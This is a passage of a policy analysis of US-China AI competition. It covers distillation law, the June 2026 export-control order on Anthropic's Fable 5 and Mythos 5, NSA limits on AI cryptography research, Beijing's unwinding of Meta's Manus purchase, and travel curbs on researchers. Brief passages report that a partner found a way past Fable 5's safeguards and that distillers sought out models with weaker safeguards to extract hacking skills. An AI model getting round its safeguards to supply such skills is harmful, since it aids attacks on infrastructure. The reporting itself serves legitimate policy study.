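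Trade-secret law fits distillation less well than it fit Ding's case, because it is hard to call a model's answers secret when a company sells them to millions of customers. Toner suggests that a rival who uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might still be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* considers the law against unauthorised computer access a better fit, because the Chinese labs allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. Under either law, American prosecutors could rarely bring the accused to court. The article is also wary of the 2022 sanctions law that the State Department later used against Ding's business contacts, because it is unsettled whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets.

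Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously a week later, according to WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The government would publish a list of them, decide whether to put them on the Entity List, and have the power to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends making the asset freezes optional, arguing that a president who can withhold sanctions has something to bargain with. It also predicts that the assessments will show how much each lab depends on distillation, which would fill the largest gap in the public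 record.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on July 23 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. In mid-November the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions by referring to earlier statements like this one. The threat is risky for both sides, since Beijing could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals. WYSU quotes Chan as saying in April that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a state visit.

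Z.ai's case gives reason to doubt that the Entity List would achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. A year and a half later it was still producing leading open-weight models, and Anthropic was accusing it of distilling Claude. A listing restricts what American suppliers may send to a company, which could make chips harder to get, but it does little to stop the company from obtaining answers under another name.

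There is also a military argument for acting against distillation. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, have found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says that its models' safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from them. If the Chinese armed forces gain distilled skills through models like DeepSeek's, the American government has an interest in stopping distillation even if the companies' commercial losses are small.

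### Beijing's reply and the charge of double standards

China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It said distillation was a common practice, including among American companies. In the Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry calling distillation a neutral technique. None of these statements directly addresses the claim that particular labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

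Chinese officials were more flexible in private meetings in Chengdu in July. When American officials raised the subject, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, though it made no firm commitments. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry where the line falls between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection. In January, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial purposes, but the government documents Reuters read contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

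The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss, because American labs trained their own models on books, articles and websites, often without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with Anthropic, responded to its February report by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

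Just Security's article on imposing costs replies that the two cases differ because authors can sue an American lab in American courts, and the Chinese labs allegedly used fraud against a company in a rival state. The settlement supports the first point, since the authors were paid. But these differences justify government action much better than they justify the labs' grievance. A company that believes it may learn from other people's published work needs a reason why others may not learn from its own, and a clause in its terms of service is a fairly weak reason. The labs' complaint about fraudulent accounts is stronger.

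Know-how also moves from Chinese labs to American companies. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its latest product on an open model from Moonshot.

### Defending a model that is for sale

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that distillation is ultimately a technical problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Labs use software and human reviewers to look for suspicious request patterns, and Anthropic can require customers it has doubts about to prove their identity. Anthropic also now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copied transcripts are less useful for training.

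These measures catch some honest customers. Chan compares finding distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". More troublingly, the September advisory suggested that providers could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital or an engineering firm could reasonably refuse to buy from a company that did this.

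Companies could catch more distillation by sharing what they know, because a distiller blocked by one lab can go to another. According to Anthropic, researchers at Z.ai gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April that they share little about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission resolved similar doubts about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014 with a short policy statement. The Law Reform Institute has asked them to do the same for distillation. Such a statement would take little effort and would not require anyone to decide how much distillation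 has helped China.

Toner favours such measures because they also help against hackers and insiders, and she warns that a narrow campaign against distillation could draw effort away from those threats. Lambert doubts that any lab can fully prevent distillation while it sells access to its best models through an API, and he expects chip restrictions to do far more. He adds that a lab could keep those models inside its own products, but that no leading lab is likely to give up API sales soon.

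Anthropic's experience suggests that keeping a model off the general market protects it from distillation. As of September, the company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. But a lab that withholds a model loses most of the customers who would pay for it, and frontier labs need that income to buy the chips that the rest of their lead depends on.

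## The June 2026 export-control order on two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips since 2022 but had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

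### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive computer security work.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, before any foreign national could use either model. He said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

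The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-Europe relations, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company given so little time and information might well refuse.

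Anthropic also replied that, in its own tests, weaker models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the reported case. If that is right, the order withheld from Chinese intelligence a capability that Moonshot, a Chinese company, already supplied. But the tests covered only one reported technique, so they don't rule out another that would unlock abilities only the newest models have.

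Lutnick partly relented on June 26 with a second letter, which let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

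By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warning of serious misuse, and computing power for official testing and research. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

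### How export law reaches technology

American export rules cover information as well as goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, control "technology", which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer who emails the design of a controlled chip to a factory abroad has therefore exported technology.

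An export can also take place entirely inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The idea is that a foreign engineer who learns a controlled process can take that knowledge home. An American chipmaker that shows such a process to a Chinese citizen on a work visa needs the same kind of licence as one that sends the documents to China. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule would not cover sharing technology with an insider who had Linwei Ding's status.

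BIS normally imposes controls by publishing rules, but it can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a public rule.

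Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind, but far broader. He relied on a rule about military intelligence users and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the military intelligence rule an odd choice, because it applies to specific countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied equally to Canadians.

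### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

For a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers, Rozenshtein considers separately the weights, the outputs and access to the running model.

| What Commerce might control | Whether it fits export law | Whom the control would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Best fit, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with the file |
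| Dangerous outputs | Arguable, if an answer is information necessary for a controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | Doubtful, since BIS has said that remote use of software is not an export | Every foreign user |

The order fell in the last row. A customer who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, design or code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend BIS's power to remote use, had passed only the House.

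A Harvard Law Review essay expects the government to respond that selling a model's answers might amount to releasing the technology if a rival can use them to rebuild much of the model's skill, a process called distillation. The essay rejects this argument by comparing a model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the original source code.

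The comparison understates how practical distillation is. But a distiller never obtains the weights or the methods behind the model, so the essay is probably right about current law. In any case, copying wasn't Lutnick's stated concern.

The export rules do not cover software that its maker has distributed widely. Harvard Law Review offers this as a possible defence for Anthropic, but it seems to fit a company that publishes its weights much better than one that sells access. If so, export law restricts labs that keep their models closed the most, which is an odd result for a government trying to protect a lead over China.

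No court has ruled on these issues. Legion, a legal software start-up with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. In November, BIS published a rule on rented chips that took a similarly broad view of remote use, so a court may still have to decide the question.

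### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was narrower. It would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. Companies would have needed permission to send the weights abroad, but customers there could still have used the models on servers in the United States. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Commerce never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

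The control list therefore had no entry for AI models that Lutnick could rely on in June 2026. The administration had rejected a public rule on model weights as too burdensome, but it then imposed a far wider restriction on one company by private letter.

For competition with China, controlling model weights matters more than controlling hosted access. Someone who uses a hosted model has to get past its safeguards each time, and the developer can close the account, but whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model for good. The Diffusion Rule would still have done less than it seems, because American labs had no plans to send their best weights to China and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. It would probably have mainly affected which foreign data centres American labs could use to run their models.

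### What the order cost

The order also hurt American companies that had done nothing wrong. Legion said that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the claim sounds exaggerated. Compliance was a more ordinary burden, but it affected many more companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the models, including software that automatically adopts the newest model, and to work out which employees were foreign nationals.

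The labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the labs' own engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, Rozenshtein points out that the ban might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and for Mythos 5, Lutnick took two weeks to exempt them.

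The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. Axios reports that the shutdown caused uncertainty among allies and hurt their cyber capabilities. CEPA describes angry Europeans and warns allied governments that Washington can now use access to AI as a foreign policy tool. Neither quotes an allied official, so it is hard to know how strong the anger was.

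Sakana, a Japanese lab, responded to the order by advertising its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The administration's plan for winning the race is to have other countries build on American technology, but buyers will be slower to do that if Washington can cut off their access at short notice.

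Some critics also claim that the order helped Chinese developers catch up. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, and promoted it as a model that customers anywhere could download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply and deny that it was a coincidence. But no lab can train a model in a day, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, though much of that rise must have come before June.

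Even on a generous estimate, China gained little time. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a lead of six or seven months, and the order stopped Anthropic from selling two models but not from training new ones. Chinese labs that might have distilled Fable 5 also couldn't use it during the shutdown. If China gained anything lasting, it was probably customers who now trust American suppliers less.

### Whether a state should be able to block a release

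There is a good case for letting a government stop a model's release. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who opposed the order, accept that a model like this could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. A developer that has just spent heavily on a model is poorly placed to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

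Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made much the same argument shortly before the letter arrived. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. He wanted the government to be able to block models that this testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) again supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and set out in statute.

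The June order went through very little process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness supposedly justified the order. Publishing CAISI's assessment would settle whether they did.

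The choice of company also looked political. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its software be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. But OpenAI also limited the release of its next model to a small group of partners in June, at the government's request, which is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general and not only about Anthropic.

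An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system in which developers may share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. Asked during testimony what would happen if a lab didn't volunteer, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that a lab needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

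A better law could keep the speed of a private letter, for example by allowing an emergency order for a few days and then requiring published reasons and court review. It could also direct the power at the countries that worry Washington most. BIS added no names to the Entity List, Chinese or otherwise, between October 2025 and the July hearing, the longest gap since 2008. During that time it cut off Britain and Japan from an American model.

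### The dispute over cryptography

In December the government's concern shifted from a finished product to what the labs had discovered. Public-key cryptography, which protects websites, payments and messages, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A shortcut for solving one of these problems weakens every system that depends on it. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which experts expect to be too hard even for quantum computers.

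Labs had found weaknesses before and published them. In the summer Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, after telling HAWK's designers in June and giving the government and industry partners advance copies. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. According to thezvi's timeline of that week in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one paper contains an attack that would beat earlier methods on a quantum computer, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

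Other discoveries stayed private. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today and reported them to the government. On December 2, American security agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

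Fear of China was part of the reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), an Axios article reposted on LessWrong by interstice, reports that some intelligence officials thought China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The labs believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, December 4, 2026). She opposes slowing the research itself, since no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

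OpenAI and Anthropic cited her essay in a joint statement the next day. In OpenAI's published version, they said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new American standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, but they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

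Goldwasser is probably right about the long run, but a few months could matter a great deal. If Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, they may not be able to make the same discoveries until other organisations have replaced at least some vulnerable systems. Stealing the findings would remove that delay. This is a strong reason to guard them but a much weaker reason to stop looking, because a lab that stops won't learn which other systems are unsafe.

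Secrecy also offers less protection once rivals know there is something to find. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

In response to the lattice papers, more than 20 outside cryptographers asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. That information would help defenders decide what to trust, but it would also show attackers where to look. But the mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping even the harmless lattice papers secret for weeks had caused needless panic.

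Axios also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several of them. If this is accurate, the June order was the visible part of a larger system of control. Axios does not name the models or explain why officials keep the practice quiet.

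## Manus, travel limits and the movement of researchers

China also tries to stop AI know-how from leaving the country. In April 2026, two months before Washington's order on Anthropic's models, Beijing made Meta undo its purchase of Manus. Chinese engineers had founded the company in Beijing and moved it to Singapore. China has since tightened travel limits on AI staff and proposed export controls on its most advanced models.

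### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, also called Manus, that plans tasks and uses other software to carry them out. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and his co-founders released it by invitation in March 2025. According to a chronology published by the legal directory Chambers, the early version came from a Beijing company that Xiao's team set up in 2022. A related company in Singapore followed around 2023. In the spring of 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and a few months later Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of over $100 million.

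Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes that Manus's value reportedly lay in its algorithms, its system design and its way of coordinating several models (Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*). A company can develop this kind of know-how about using models without training its own frontier model.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on December 29, 2025. The companies never disclosed the price, which Reuters put at about $2 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China.

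China's commerce ministry said on January 8 that it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, according to China Daily. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told both men that they could travel within China but not leave it, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said in April that it was not aware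 of the matter. Whether the ban was formal seems to have made little difference, since in August Xiao was still telling staff he hoped to return to Singapore soon.

On April 27 the NDRC's office for security review of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it, as CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) reported. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

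### How Chinese law reached a Singapore company

Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that Beijing had never publicly used this review before. Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, but China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Rules in force since 2021 require a review when a foreign buyer gains control of a business in key technologies. If the review finds a threat to national security, officials can prohibit the deal or, if it has already closed, order the parties to undo it.

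The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" without mentioning shares in any particular company. Chambers infers that officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. That is plausible, but only the NDRC could confirm it, and Chinese law allows no appeal against a security decision. In the American case against TikTok, by contrast, Congress published its reasons for forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app, and TikTok was able to argue its side up to the Supreme Court, where it lost.

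The commerce ministry had also mentioned technology-export law, but no agency has publicly found that Manus broke it. In the existing control list, the entry closest to Manus's business covers speech and AI interaction technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. That entry may not have covered a general-purpose agent, which would explain why Beijing relied on investment law.

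### The buyback

Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). At that point, in June, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. The eventual buyers, mostly earlier shareholders including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), paid Meta $2 billion, according to *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (Caixin, 2026).

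RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders. It also reports that Benchmark stayed out of the buyback and that Tencent would take over most of Benchmark's stake, becoming the largest shareholder with a minority holding. Manus would stay in Singapore.

Manus became independent again on September 1, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. By the end of the month it was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned the year before (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*).

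Beijing recovered the company more completely than the know-how. Meta had quickly built Manus into its products, including its advertising systems, and its engineers had months to learn how the agent worked. An order can return shares and delete data, but it can't erase what those engineers know. The Manus team was probably the more valuable part of the purchase, though, and Meta lost it. Other founders also learned that moving to Singapore does not leave them free to sell to an American buyer.

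### Permission to travel

In early 2025, before Meta bought Manus, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* lists data leaks, technology theft and poaching as the reported worries.

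In May 2026, Bloomberg reported much stricter limits in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but extending travel controls to private firms was new. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

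Both reports rely on unnamed people, and China's industry ministry did not respond to questions. Nobody has published the number of people affected.

A separate, public rule, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on September 15. It allows the commerce ministry and other agencies to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the order sets no time limit for such a ban and that the person may get no advance notice. Immigration officials said the order would not restrict normal travel (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026)).

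Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* interprets the order as allowing a ban only when there has been a violation, not solely because of someone's occupation or employer. If that is right, Order 841 can't be the basis for the approvals Bloomberg described, which apply to people because of their work. Those approvals seem to rest on unpublished official instructions, which makes them hard to challenge.

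### The draft list of controlled AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the proposal would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The prohibited group includes models trained on core data, the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law.

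The draft would require a licence for a model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 calculations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it is among the world's best on certain measures. Core technology includes the weights, source code, design and training methods, so the draft covers know-how as well as finished models. It also covers agents that can plan tasks and use tools with enough skill.

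The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above the parameter limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its pretraining took roughly 10^25 calculations, estimated from its training tokens and active weights. Both figures are below the limits, but a high enough ranking could still bring the model under the curbs.

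The treatment of a covered model would depend on how it reaches foreigners. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, report the commerce ministry's explanation:

| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs it locally for a foreign customer | Export licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
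| Releases it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not a technology export |

The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so it does not ban open-weight models, which serve China's aims abroad. But even an automatic licence would give the ministry notice of each release and a procedure it could slow down later. The draft is narrower on hosted access than Washington's June order, which barred foreigners from even using a model.

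The list was still a draft in mid-November, but the announcement's requirement that companies register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect at once. Exports include cases where a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of technology in China, which closely resembles the Manus deal.

Beijing has also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms, according to The Straits Times. The law firm Withers reports that China's securities regulator is pushing domestic companies that list in Hong Kong to do so directly, without the offshore holding companies that foreign investors have preferred. Together, these steps would make it harder to sell companies like Manus abroad.

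### Where the researchers are

In 2020 the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, estimated that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent. It sampled researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and counted them as Chinese if they had taken their first degree in China. Most of the Chinese researchers worked in the United States, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that almost three-fifths of all top AI researchers worked there in 2019. If just over half of the Chinese researchers did, they made up at least a quarter of America's top AI researchers.

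In a later Carnegie study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up the 100 top-tier Chinese researchers in that sample who had been at American universities or companies in 2019. They found that 87 were still doing research at American institutions, a loss of about 2% a year. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Some of the other 13 may have gone to a third country or left research rather than moved to China. An earlier study by Georgetown's CSET found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed at least five years.

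These studies cover people who had already settled in America, so they can't show where younger researchers choose to start. In the Paulson study's new sample from 2022, the share of top researchers working in the United States had fallen from almost three-fifths to two-fifths. Both results can be true, because most people in the first sample could have stayed while many of the newcomers in the second worked elsewhere.

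The best-known evidence on the other side is Zegart and Johnston's April 2025 study of DeepSeek, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which traced the past affiliations of the company's paper authors. It found that only 24% had any American ties and that 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States, so about 9% of all the authors had spent longer than a year there. Nearly 70% of those with American ties were working in China by the time of the study.

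A 2026 update, Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, gives a similar figure for a larger group. It reports that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

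Hoover's figure of 70% ending up in China is compatible with Carnegie's figure of 87% staying in America because the two studies tracked different groups. Carnegie started with people who were in the United States, while the Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Most people in the second group will be in China, so the Hoover figure is very weak evidence of how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to go home. It is better evidence that a strong Chinese lab can recruit mainly at home. Stanford HAI, which collaborated on the Hoover study, concludes that the United States cannot take a lead in talent for granted.

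### Whether returning researchers carry secrets home

Some prominent researchers have returned to China. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. Money is a weaker explanation for such moves than for moves to the United States, since American labs pay far more. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, that American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. However, one hire may matter more at a Chinese lab because its staff is much smaller.

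Every returning researcher brings some knowledge, but much of it isn't secret. Yao is best known for ReAct, a method he published before joining OpenAI that makes a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching. He must also have learned unpublished things at OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell how much of that he has used, or separate it from the general skill any employee may lawfully take to a new job. Copying files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, is a different matter and leaves a record.

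DeepSeek is weak evidence for the claim that returning researchers carry secrets. Most of the researchers on its papers had no American ties, and those who spent a year in the United States probably spent it at a university, where researchers publish their results. Johnston and Zegart write that returnees carry "methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system", which is probably true, but that doesn't mean they knew how OpenAI trained its first reasoning model.

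A method that a researcher takes home loses its value within months, because rivals would have found it by then anyway. Judgement about which experiments to run should stay useful for much longer. This tacit knowledge is probably the main thing China gains from a senior hire, and secrecy rules do little to stop researchers from taking it with them.

The counts can't settle the question because they treat a visiting student the same as the head of a pretraining team, and they miss knowledge shared in a phone call or at a conference. A better test would compare Chinese labs before and after they hired people from American frontier labs, accounting for chips and distillation. Tencent is an early case. About a year after Yao joined, the Chinese models closest to the frontier still came mainly from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But a single hire is weak evidence, and a year may be too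 short to rebuild a lab.

### Whether tighter American screening would help China

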